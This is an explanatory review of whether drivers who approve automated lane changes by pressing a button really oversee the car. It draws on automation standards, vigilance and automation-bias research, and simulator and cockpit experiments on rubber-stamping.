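# Driver Approval of Automated Driving Manoeuvres and Whether It Provides Real Oversight

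## What it means for a driver to approve an automated manoeuvre

Some cars on sale can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on suitable roads with a person behind the wheel, and some of these also plan manoeuvres. When such a car comes up behind a slow lorry, it may propose a lane change and steer into the next lane only if the driver agrees, for example by pressing a button. A request for a person to approve an action before the car carries it out is a *confirmation prompt*, and a manoeuvre that goes ahead only after that approval is a *driver-confirmed manoeuvre*.

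How much the driver decides depends on what they do between seeing the prompt and pressing the button. A driver who looks over, sees a motorcycle in the next lane and refuses the manoeuvre has controlled the car. Approval only delays the manoeuvre if the driver presses the button just because the prompt appeared.

### Who has to watch the road

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which introduced its levels of driving automation in 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the edition in use, and handouts for the public such as PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still follow its six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Three of them matter here, and a one-page chart from SAE (2021) gives the driver's duty at each:

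- At Level 2 the car steers and controls speed, but the person is still driving. They must supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever safety calls for it.
- At Level 3 the car does all the driving under limited conditions. The person may stop watching, but must drive when the car requests it.
- At Level 4 the car also drives only under set conditions, and within them it never requires the person to take over.

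These levels describe duties, which people may or may not carry out. The joint ISO and SAE text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, states that a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Calling a system "Level 2" therefore identifies who should be watching the road but doesn't establish that anyone is.

A driver who gets a prompt at Level 2 should therefore already know what is in the next lane. At Level 3, the driver may have spent the last ten minutes on a phone and have only a few seconds to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

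### One lane change, step by step

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets out what has to happen when a Level 2 car on a motorway is catching up with a lorry. It covers Level 2 assistance, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". The regulation comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules are applied in much of the world outside the United States.

1. The sensors pick up the lorry, and the software looks for a gap in the next lane. The system may propose a change only for a justifiable reason, and not where the change would knowingly make other drivers brake or swerve unreasonably.
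2. A visual signal shows the driver the proposed manoeuvre.
3. The driver checks the mirrors and the blind spot and judges the gap.
4. The driver approves.
5. The system checks again. Even with approval in hand it must not start unless the target lane is free and the reason for the change still exists.
6. The indicator flashes, normally for at least three seconds before the front wheel crosses the lane marking. The car then moves across, settles in the new lane and switches the indicator off.

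The driver can cancel the lane change by turning the steering wheel, which must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the effort of holding up a five-kilogram bag. The indicator phase gives the driver a few seconds to reconsider after approving the change. The system can also abandon the change, and must then alert the driver with a light plus a sound or a vibration.

If the driver does nothing at step 4, the car stays in its lane behind the lorry, and the journey is slower.

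### Four ways of dividing the decision

Confirmation is one of four common arrangements. In a *driver-commanded manoeuvre*, the driver requests a lane change, usually with the indicator, and the system performs it. With a *veto window*, the car announces a manoeuvre and goes ahead unless the driver stops it within a short period. In a *system-initiated manoeuvre*, the car starts the manoeuvre without the driver's approval.

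Engineers often place such arrangements on a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At the bottom the human makes every choice. At the top the computer acts without regard to the human. The step that matters for cars lies in the middle, between level 5, where the machine acts if the human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the human objects in time. (These numbers have nothing to do with the SAE levels.)

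| Arrangement | What starts the manoeuvre | If the driver does nothing | Place on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-commanded | The driver's request | The car stays in its lane | Below 5 |
| Driver-confirmed | The driver's approval of the car's proposal | The car stays in its lane | 5 |
| Veto window | The end of the waiting period | The car changes lanes | 6 |
| System-initiated | The car's own decision | The car changes lanes | 7 or higher |

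Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, compared levels 5 and 6 in a driving simulator. Forty people rode in a simulated Level 3 car that came up behind a traffic jam moving at 20 km/h while the next lane flowed at 60 km/h. The car gave four seconds' notice of the jam, then displayed a message for six seconds. In the level 5 version, the driver could press a button to approve an automatic overtaking manoeuvre, and the car stayed in the jam if the driver did nothing. In the level 6 version, the button cancelled the manoeuvre, and the car moved into the faster lane if the driver did nothing. Muslim and colleagues treat level 6 as the borderline at which the human still has the final authority. That seems to overstate the driver's authority, which lasts only six seconds and depends on the driver noticing the message.

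The distinction between a veto window and a system-initiated manoeuvre is less clear in practice than in the table. UNECE requires that the driver get enough notice to react before a system-initiated manoeuvre, at least three seconds where possible, which amounts to a short veto window. According to 2026 minutes available on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway has reservations about extending such manoeuvres because they may bring driver assistance too close to fully automated driving.

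*Constitutive vs. Corrective (2026)* distinguishes more clearly between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the system cannot act without the person's approval, whereas at level 6 it can, and the person can only correct it by using a veto. If the person falls asleep, nothing happens at level 5, but every action goes ahead at level 6. However, the paper points out that someone who really monitors the system and can step in may provide better oversight than someone who approves perfunctorily.

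The single scale also doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. In *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving*, Walch, Colley and Weber (2019) cite an older division of automated work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a level 5 lane change, the driver does only part of the choosing. The car has already gathered and analysed the information, and it asks the driver to approve its conclusion.

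### Why approval differs from a takeover

Level 3 cars also issue *takeover requests*, which may look much like confirmation prompts, with a message and a chime, but require the driver to take over driving. Muslim and colleagues use separate names for the two. A "request to intervene" typically comes when the system has reached a limit or a collision threatens, while a "request to engage" comes in a non-critical situation and does not oblige the driver to take the wheel. An unanswered confirmation prompt counts as a refusal, but if a takeover request goes unanswered, the car has to handle the situation itself, and quickly.

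Walch and colleagues distinguish takeovers from what they call cooperation by whether the driving mode changes. A takeover switches the car from automated to manual driving. In cooperation, the driver helps to decide during a short, self-contained exchange while the car continues to drive itself. Cooperation is appealing partly because takeovers have known problems. Drivers who have lost track of the traffic respond late or incorrectly even when they have plenty of time, and their steering can be unsteady afterwards.

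A driver who approves an automated lane change doesn't have to steer, but to approve it well they need to know as much about the next lane as they would to change lanes well manually. The large literature on takeover times therefore applies only in part, because how quickly someone can take the wheel is poor evidence of how well they judge a gap in traffic.

### When approval is informed

Approval is *informed* when the driver has checked the relevant traffic, understands what the car will do, has enough time to decide, either has information the car lacks or has independently checked its conclusion, and can refuse without penalty.

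Writers on AI oversight in general list similar conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* holds that reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both permission and the ability to change what happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* takes four requirements from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (not being tired or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly. The five conditions for drivers assume self-control and motivation. Automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less when it usually works, makes that assumption less reliable.

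Before a lane change, a driver should look at the mirror and the blind spot on the side the car will move towards. Researchers measure where drivers look by filming their faces and tracking their eyes. In the experiment by Muslim and colleagues, everyone who changed lanes by hand first checked the right-hand mirror for at least two seconds. When the car steered, 11 of the 36 people who approved the manoeuvre pressed the button without checking that mirror. Asking drivers about their attention would have missed differences of this kind, because they rated it about the same under every design even though the eye tracker recorded clear differences in how much they looked away from the road.

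A glance shows only that the driver's eyes moved. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. It counts a driver as visually re-engaged after a minimum of 200 milliseconds of gaze towards any area relevant to the driving task, which need not be the mirror.

To understand a proposal, the driver needs to know which lane the car will enter, when, and whether the system is proposing one manoeuvre or several, since the UN rules let a system present a connected series as one proposal. An experimenter can test this by pausing the simulation after the prompt, asking the driver what the car will do next, and comparing the answer with what the car then does. Correct predictions are better evidence of understanding than the driver's own rating of it.

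UNECE requires that drivers have "sufficient time" to confirm a manoeuvre but gives no figure. Drivers who had six seconds to veto an overtaking manoeuvre told Muslim and colleagues that this was very short, with faster cars passing in the next lane. Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret without data on where the driver looked, because a quick press may come from a driver who was watching all along or from one who never looked. A driver's check of the road can also be out of date by the time the car moves over, since a car in the next lane going 30 km/h faster gains 25 metres during three seconds of indicating.

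If a driver approves a manoeuvre only because the dashboard shows an empty lane, the approval repeats the system's own judgement, including any error in it. A driver who looks out of the window can add independent information. When the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the UN rules have the system assume that one is at the edge of their detection range, travelling at the speed limit plus ten per cent or at 130 km/h, whichever is lower. A car doing 180 km/h on an unrestricted stretch of German motorway is faster than the system assumes, and the driver may well see it coming. Experimenters can test which source drivers rely on by making the display contradict the simulated road and checking which one the drivers' answers match.

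**Freedom to refuse.** Turning down a lane change usually causes only a small delay. Refusing is harder if the car keeps repeating the prompt or if staying in lane means missing an exit. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, whether a person can feasibly intervene depends partly on effort, cost and delay, as well as on formal authority. Lack of choice may also affect how people see their own part in the outcome. In the drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me (2026)*, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Researchers can count how often drivers turn down proposals that are safe but unwelcome. If drivers never do, either the proposals are excellent or the choice is not real, and the count alone cannot show which.

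### Meaningful human control

These conditions reflect a broader idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments asked for *meaningful human control* over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the slogan into a theory and extended it to automated driving. They start by observing that a human in the loop may be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from earlier writers on weapons. Their theory sets two necessary conditions for such control.

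The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Its precise form borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A response must be right, and it must also be one that would have been different had the facts been different. A driver who approves a lane change when the lane is clear meets this standard only if they would have refused had a motorcycle been there. Someone who always presses yes is right when the lane is clear but would also have approved with the motorcycle there, and on an ordinary drive nobody can tell them from a driver who would have refused.

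The *tracing* condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and realises that others may hold them responsible for it. The condition is not met if one person has the understanding and another accepts the responsibility. In a military example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that carries over easily to cars, the engineers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to the user, who accepts it but overrates the system.

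On one account, meaningful human control does not require a button press for every manoeuvre, because designers and lawmakers can provide the control, as can a road layout that keeps automated cars away from cyclists. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested in law.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of control. They put 24 drivers in a simulator whose automation would steer towards a motorcycle without warning during a series of overtaking manoeuvres. After each run, the drivers rated their control, their responsibility and how well they and the car understood each other, and the researchers compared these ratings with forces at the steering wheel. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the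 less the driver felt that the car understood them. The study is more useful for its method than for its numbers, because the drivers corrected the steering rather than answering prompts, and all were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community.

For confirmation prompts, the tracking condition suggests a simpler measurement, which is to propose an unsafe manoeuvre and see whether the driver refuses it. This requires two rates, the share of unsafe proposals that the driver refuses and the share of safe ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe. A driver who refuses one in ten at random turns down about 100, including about one of the unsafe ones. That leaves about nine *erroneous approvals*, which are approvals of a manoeuvre that is unsafe at that moment. A driver who refuses eight of the unsafe proposals and 20 of the safe ones makes only 28 refusals but leaves just two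 erroneous approvals. Refusals protect people only when the proposed manoeuvre is unsafe. An experiment without unsafe proposals, such as the one by Muslim and colleagues, can reveal *rubber-stamping* (approval without a check that could have led to a refusal), but it cannot show how often drivers would catch the car's mistakes.

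## Why approval could become a habit

Even careful drivers may come to approve manoeuvres without checking them, because conscientious people also tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Researchers who studied radar operators, control rooms and cockpits had reached this conclusion long before cars could change lanes by themselves. They explain it in several ways, and each explanation leads to a different expectation about confirmation prompts.

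Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including monitoring the automation. Owners install a controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check it. Because the computer works faster and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable".

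A gap in traffic is easier to judge than a chemical process, so the problem is probably milder in a car. But Bainbridge discussed a remedy much like the confirm button. Managers made operators log the readings of a steady process to keep them attentive, and she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also saw little point in having a computer instruct someone who only passes the instruction on, since the computer could operate a more reliable device instead.

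A simulator study could test whether pressing a button to approve a lane change is like filling in a log. Researchers would pause the simulation just after the driver approves and ask what is in the next lane. If the comparison holds, these drivers will know no more than drivers whose car announced the same lane change without asking for approval, so clearly better answers would show that it is wrong.

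### Watching for something that rarely happens

People get worse at monitoring a display on which very little happens, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Bainbridge drew on research that Mackworth began with radar operators in the 1940s, and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching such a display for more than about half an hour. McWilliams and Ward (2021) write in *Underload on the Road* that most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

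*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether drivers show the same decline. Participants watched for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed. Drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). After a follow-up study, DeLucia told Rice University in *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that the known difficulty of monitoring over time extends to automated cars.

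It is less clear why attention fades. McWilliams and Ward describe two mechanisms. Staying focused uses up attention even when a task is undemanding, and a bored mind wanders to other things. They report that people often rate their workload as lower after a partly automated drive than after a manual one, whereas participants in Greenlee and colleagues' experiment found monitoring demanding and stressful. The difference could matter for prompts. An occasional question may help drivers who drift off because they have too little to do, but it places another demand on drivers who are worn out by watching.

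Other experiments show a weaker effect or none. In *Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study, neither time nor driving mode had an overall effect on how quickly people responded to hazards, though responses slowed slightly over time when the car drove itself. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared manual and partly automated driving on real roads, with 71 people in four models of car, and found no difference in arousal or mental demand. But *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021) found that supervising brought out sleepiness more than manual driving did, in simulator experiments with 59 people and drives of about 48 minutes. The decline looks well supported for long, dull simulated drives but uncertain for ordinary traffic, which gives people more to look at.

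A confirmation prompt also changes the task by signalling when the driver should look. Vigilance theory still implies that drivers will refuse a smaller share of unsafe proposals in the fortieth minute than in the fifth. If the share stays level, the prompt has turned one long watch into a series of short judgements, and vigilance research has little bearing on confirmation.

### Relying on the car's judgement

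Even an alert driver may not check a manoeuvre before approving it. Researchers had usually treated automation complacency separately from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of searching for information oneself. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

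On this account, drivers skip the mirror check because their attention seems more useful elsewhere. After 200 uneventful lane changes, checking has never changed the outcome, while reading a message on the phone brings some reward every time. If this is right, drivers with a second task will check less and less, while drivers without one will hardly change. If drivers without a second task stop checking just as fast, competition for attention is not the cause.

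In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) distinguish automation bias, which incorrect advice triggers, from complacency, which missing advice exposes. A proposal to move into an occupied lane is incorrect advice, so erroneous approvals mainly reflect automation bias. An experimenter could test this by putting the same motorcycle in every driver's mirror and giving only half the drivers a display that shows the lane as empty. Automation bias should lead the drivers with the display to approve the move more often. If they refuse just as often as the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

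However, agreeing with the machine shows bias only when drivers could have checked its advice and did not. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had 54 people at a driving simulator answer spoken suggestions about overtaking, avoiding collisions and choosing routes. A voice first told them that the system was right 60%, 90% or 99% of the time. They followed its suggestions more often as the stated accuracy rose, though always less often than that accuracy, taken at face value, would have justified. They had little else to go on, so following advice described as 99% accurate was reasonable.

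The effect of time pressure depended on the task. Zhang and colleagues gave another 54 people between half a second and two and a half seconds to answer, and one participant described the strategy as "to press what I hear". The shortest deadline increased obedience only in the collision task. In the overtaking task, it made people more likely to stay put, whatever the system suggested. A driver under time pressure may therefore refuse a lane change out of caution, which is safer than approving it by reflex but still doesn't involve judging whether the system's suggestion is right.

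### Approving instead of planning

A driver who approves a lane change instead of planning it can skip the search for a gap. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants an expert system that helped with a navigation task, and then the system failed. *Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what will happen next. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control participants kept during normal operation had a large effect on their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss of awareness was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

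A passive person also knows less about the current situation when a decision is needed. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a driver who looks up at a prompt has a few seconds to understand the traffic.

If passivity is the cause, drivers who command a lane change with the indicator should know more about the next lane than drivers who approve the same lane change proposed by the car, even when both have equal time to look. If both groups know the same amount, a driver-confirmed manoeuvre has no disadvantage compared with a driver-commanded one.

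### Getting used to the question

People also get used to the prompt itself. The closest research concerns computer security warnings, which users see often and nearly always dismiss without harm. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) examines *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The brain automatically compares each later warning with that model and suppresses its response if the two match. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports brain scans in which activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at only the second exposure.

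Vance and colleagues then followed people for longer, using brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined and recovered only partly overnight. The eye tracking also showed the overnight recovery shrinking as the week went on, but the brain scans did not confirm this. In a three-week field experiment, the share of people who heeded privacy permission warnings when installing phone apps fell substantially. Warnings that kept changing their appearance stayed more effective, and *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) put the gain at 20 percent.

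Vance and colleagues list some earlier experiments that are even more relevant to confirmation prompts. In one, after a rapid series of dialog boxes, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the text had changed. In another, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different.

Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, and the two have opposite effects in a car. Habituation makes people respond less, so a driver who no longer notices the prompt doesn't press anything, and the car stays in its lane. A habit is a learned act that a cue triggers, and it forms when people often perform the act after the cue with a satisfying result. Overtaking a lorry after pressing yes is such a result. The danger is that a driver stops paying attention to the content of the prompt but still presses yes.

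The remedy from computer security may not carry over either. Vance and colleagues held people's attention with symbols, red backgrounds and warnings that jiggled or grew. But drivers get most of what they need to know by looking in the mirror and out of the window. A jiggling prompt may draw their eyes back to the dashboard without getting them to check the blind spot.

If drivers become habituated to checking as well as to the prompt, they should glance at their mirrors less often before approving over the first few days, recover somewhat after a night's rest, and settle at a lower rate after a few weeks. If they still check as often in week three as on day one, the computer research would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

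### The case for asking

Much of the research above concerns people who only had to watch a machine, or who were interrupted by a warning they wanted to dismiss. A driver who has to answer before the car can overtake is in a different position, and there are good reasons to expect more of that driver.

Requiring drivers to act interrupts their passivity. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that people stay alert if the machine hands control back to them from time to time, and its computer simulation of an operator reproduces the effect. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (2024) recorded drivers' brain activity and found signs that messages from a partly automated car can also help. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation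 awareness and workload*, describe wider interest in intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. But pressing a button may not count as involvement, because a driver can answer a prompt without doing any of the task that they would have to do if the car handed back control.

Asking for approval may also make drivers feel responsible. A driver who pressed yes cannot easily believe that the car decided, and drivers who expect to answer for the outcome have a reason to look first. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* suggests the same. But a sense of responsibility helps only if drivers feel it before they approve, because after a collision it only settles who is to blame.

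The best argument for confirmation is that the car does not act if the driver fails to respond. Suppose a car proposes ten unsafe manoeuvres. The driver checks and refuses five, fails to notice three, and would let two pass without checking. A confirmation prompt stops the three unnoticed manoeuvres but not the two unchecked ones. With a veto window, all five go ahead because no response counts as consent.

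The advantage of confirmation in this example is exactly the number of proposals the driver leaves unanswered. It disappears if pressing becomes so automatic that the driver also approves the three proposals that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Both arrangements then let five unsafe manoeuvres through. Confirmation therefore protects a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a phone much better than one who has learned to press on cue. (The protection also assumes that staying in lane is safe, which it may not be where the lane is about to end.)

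### What an approval rate hides

A driver's approval rate alone can't show whether they are rubber-stamping. Suppose two drivers each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are unsafe. The first checks the proposals and refuses 80% of the unsafe ones and 2% of the safe ones. The second refuses 2.8% at random without looking, so both drivers approve about 97% of proposals.

| | Driver who checks | Driver who refuses at random |
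|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals refused, out of 10 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Safe proposals refused, out of 990 | 19.8 | 27.7 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Erroneous approvals | 2 | 9.7 |

Both approve 97.2% of proposals. One stops eight unsafe manoeuvres, and the other on average stops 0.28, or about one in every 3,600 proposals.

The difference barely shows in the approval rate because safe proposals far outnumber unsafe ones. If the careful driver approved every unsafe proposal and still refused 2% of the safe ones, the approval rate would rise only from 97.2% to 98.0%. An approval rate alone therefore cannot show rubber-stamping, either by drivers or by pilots who must consent to a computer's plans.

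Comparing the share of unsafe proposals a driver refuses (the *unsafe-refusal rate*) with the share of safe ones refused (the *safe-refusal rate*) shows whether the driver is responding to danger. The careful driver refuses 80% of unsafe proposals and 2% of safe ones. The random driver refuses 2.8% of each, and equal rates mean that the answers are unrelated to the danger. Neither rate is enough alone. For example, a driver who refuses everything has a perfect unsafe-refusal rate but gets no use from the feature.

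Psychologists often combine such rates into one measure of discrimination, *d′* = *z*(unsafe-refusal rate) − *z*(safe-refusal rate), where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. This gives 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9, for the careful driver and zero for the random driver. The measure separates a driver's general readiness to refuse from the ability to tell safe proposals from unsafe ones, which is useful because a driver in a hurry and a nervous driver may be equally good at judging which proposals are safe.

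### When the car is rarely wrong

If one proposal in a hundred were unsafe, which would be a terrible record for a car on sale, a driver who receives five proposals per trip would see an unsafe one every 20 trips on average. If only one in 10,000 were unsafe, the driver would see one every 2,000 trips, or nearly three years at two trips a day. Over that time, the driver gets hardly any practice at refusing unsafe proposals and a lot of evidence that checking is unnecessary.

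Endsley writes in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* that the better the automation, the less likely people are to be aware and ready to take over when it fails, and calls this the automation conundrum. Lecture slides from NASA similarly associate highly automated systems with greater benefits when they work and greater problems when they fail, but suggest that the problems shrink if people can see what the system is doing.

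People can be safer even when drivers catch fewer errors, if the software improves enough. If the software makes 10 unsafe proposals per 1,000 and the driver catches 80% of them, two get through. If better software makes only one unsafe proposal per 1,000, at most one gets through, even if the driver catches none. But if the software only halves the unsafe proposals to five and the driver's catch rate drops to 40%, three get through, one more than with the original software.

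Rare errors are just as difficult for researchers. A study needs about 62 unsafe proposals to estimate an unsafe-refusal rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. That requires about 6,200 proposals in total if one in 100 is unsafe, and more than 600,000 if one in 10,000 is, which is too many for any simulator study.

Experimenters therefore plant errors, but this changes the behaviour they are studying. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Likewise, a driver who has seen three bad proposals in an hour-long experiment will trust the system less than an owner who has seen none in a year. One way to avoid this is to show each driver only one error, and nine of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward list used a single critical event. The error then remains a surprise,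 but each person gives only one yes or no, so a refusal may come from a careful driver or from one who happened to look at the right moment.

### When driver and car miss the same hazard

A second check is most useful when it fails on different occasions from the first. Suppose the next lane is occupied on 1,000 occasions when a car is due to change lanes. The car fails to detect the other vehicle 10 times and proposes the lane change anyway. The driver looks every time but misses 5% of the vehicles. If the driver's misses are unrelated to the car's, the driver will miss an average of 0.5 of those 10 vehicles. If that 5% includes every vehicle the car missed, the driver will approve all 10 unsafe lane changes.

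Where a real driver falls between those extremes depends on why the car fails. A driver may well see the speeding car on the German motorway while it is still out of sensor range, but both the driver and the camera can miss a dark motorcycle in heavy rain. Automation bias makes drivers more likely to miss what the car misses, because it leads them to check the display instead of the mirror.

The unsafe-refusal rate therefore depends on which unsafe proposals researchers use to measure it. If they place a large lorry in plain view beside the car, they measure how drivers handle a hazard that working sensors would seldom miss. On the road, the rate that matters is the one for hazards the sensors did miss, which may be the hardest for drivers to see.

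## Experiments on whether people refuse an unsafe proposal

Few researchers have tested whether approval catches a machine's mistakes, which requires making the machine propose something wrong and seeing who refuses. The main experiments involved airline pilots in the late 1990s and three groups of drivers in simulators at Ulm University in Germany. In one of the Ulm groups, three out of four drivers approved an overtaking manoeuvre with a car coming towards them. In another, drivers accepted only about one bad proposal in seven, so the results depend a good deal on how each experiment was designed.

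### Pilots who have to agree first

Aviation researchers use the term *management by consent* for automation that cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. A confirmation prompt in a car works the same way. In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred this approach, mainly because it kept them in control. They were more willing to let the automation start actions by itself when time was short or their workload was high. In the same survey, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

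Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots could make good use of the control they have when automation needs their consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic controllers' instructions (clearances) about route, height and speed. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught.

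There were two kinds of conflict, both defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a *goal conflict*, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break a rule or be impossible to follow, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way.

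Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing more than the pilot asked. A pilot tells the flight management computer, which stores and flies the planned route, to use a different runway. The computer also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent, because they may no longer apply. If the new runway is parallel to the original, the controllers still expect the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check only that the change they expected has happened, so they see the new runway and don't look for the deletion.

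Drivers could make the same mistake when a prompt covers more than they realise. A driver who thinks they are approving a single lane change will check the next lane. If the manoeuvre crosses two lanes, the driver will have checked the first properly but not the second.

Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error, which Olson blames on a cluttered page full of similar-looking numbers. Based on eye-tracking data alone, those pilots would have appeared to check properly.

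Pilots whose system loaded each clearance into the flight computer automatically were less likely than the others to notice when a clearance to "descend" gave a higher altitude, because they were less aware of their current altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. This fits the idea that passivity reduces awareness. Pilots who enter the altitude by hand may compare it with their current one as they do so.

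Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automated system behaved wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to replace it. If car owners follow the same pattern, the risky period would come some time after the novelty has worn off, and a simulator study of first-time users would miss it.

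*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a doctoral thesis that appears to cover the same experiment, links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control, as one would expect, but also to low trust in the automation, which is harder to explain. If complacency were the only cause, pilots who distrusted the automation should have caught more. Perhaps they also understood it less well, and so had no clear expectation to check its actions against.

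The participants were professionals, and since all eight descents contained a conflict, they had some reason to become suspicious as the session went on. Both facts make their misses more troubling. However, they had to find discrepancies in data, whereas a driver deciding whether to change lanes can usually see the hazard.

Olson reports that the second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar picture of the situation. The two therefore tend to miss the same errors.

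People check a computer's advice even less when it is worded confidently. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, participants had to accept or reject a computer's diagnosis of a network and could examine data on the network's performance. The more confidently the computer's message was worded, the fewer pieces of data they looked at and the more likely they were to accept a wrong diagnosis. This is much better evidence of automation bias than the simulator drivers' answers to spoken suggestions, because those drivers could not check what they were told.

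### Overtaking with a blocked view

*Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) came closest to testing an in-car confirmation prompt that proposed a potentially fatal manoeuvre. Its 32 drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane country road. When the automated car caught up with a car doing 70 km/h, the slower car blocked its sensors, so it could not detect whether anything was coming the other way. The automated car followed 18 metres behind and displayed "Would you like to overtake?" on a touchscreen. The researchers had told the drivers that the car could not overtake automatically because its sensors were blocked.

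If the driver approved, the car indicated and pulled out by itself over two to three seconds. As it moved across, its sensors regained their view, and it returned to its own lane if it detected oncoming traffic. The driver could also cancel the manoeuvre. In the *click* version, one tap approved it and a second cancelled it. In the *hold* version, the driver kept a finger on the button until the lane change was complete, and lifting the finger cancelled it.

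Before each prompt, drivers did a memory task on the same touchscreen. A new letter appeared every 2.5 seconds, and they had to indicate whether it matched the previous letter or, in the harder version, the one before that. Each driver answered 12 prompts, not counting practice, and the road was clear every time. On average, they approved about 2.5 seconds after the prompt.

The next drive looked like another ordinary round with the harder memory task, but when the prompt appeared, an oncoming car was about 246 metres away, travelling at 100 km/h. The two cars were approaching each other at 47 metres per second, so the driver only had to wait a little over five seconds for the other car to pass. If the driver approved after the usual 2.5 seconds, the oncoming car was then about 130 metres away, and the two cars were less than three seconds from meeting.

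| What happened with the oncoming car | Click (16 drivers) | Hold (16 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| The driver waited until it had passed | 4 | 4 |
| The driver approved too early, then cancelled in time without help from the system | 1 | 3 |
| The system had to intervene at least once | 11 | 9 |

Only a quarter of the drivers finished without a cancellation or an intervention. The other 24 approved a manoeuvre at least once while the car was still approaching. The system intervened for 69% of drivers in the click version and 56% in the hold version, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.47).

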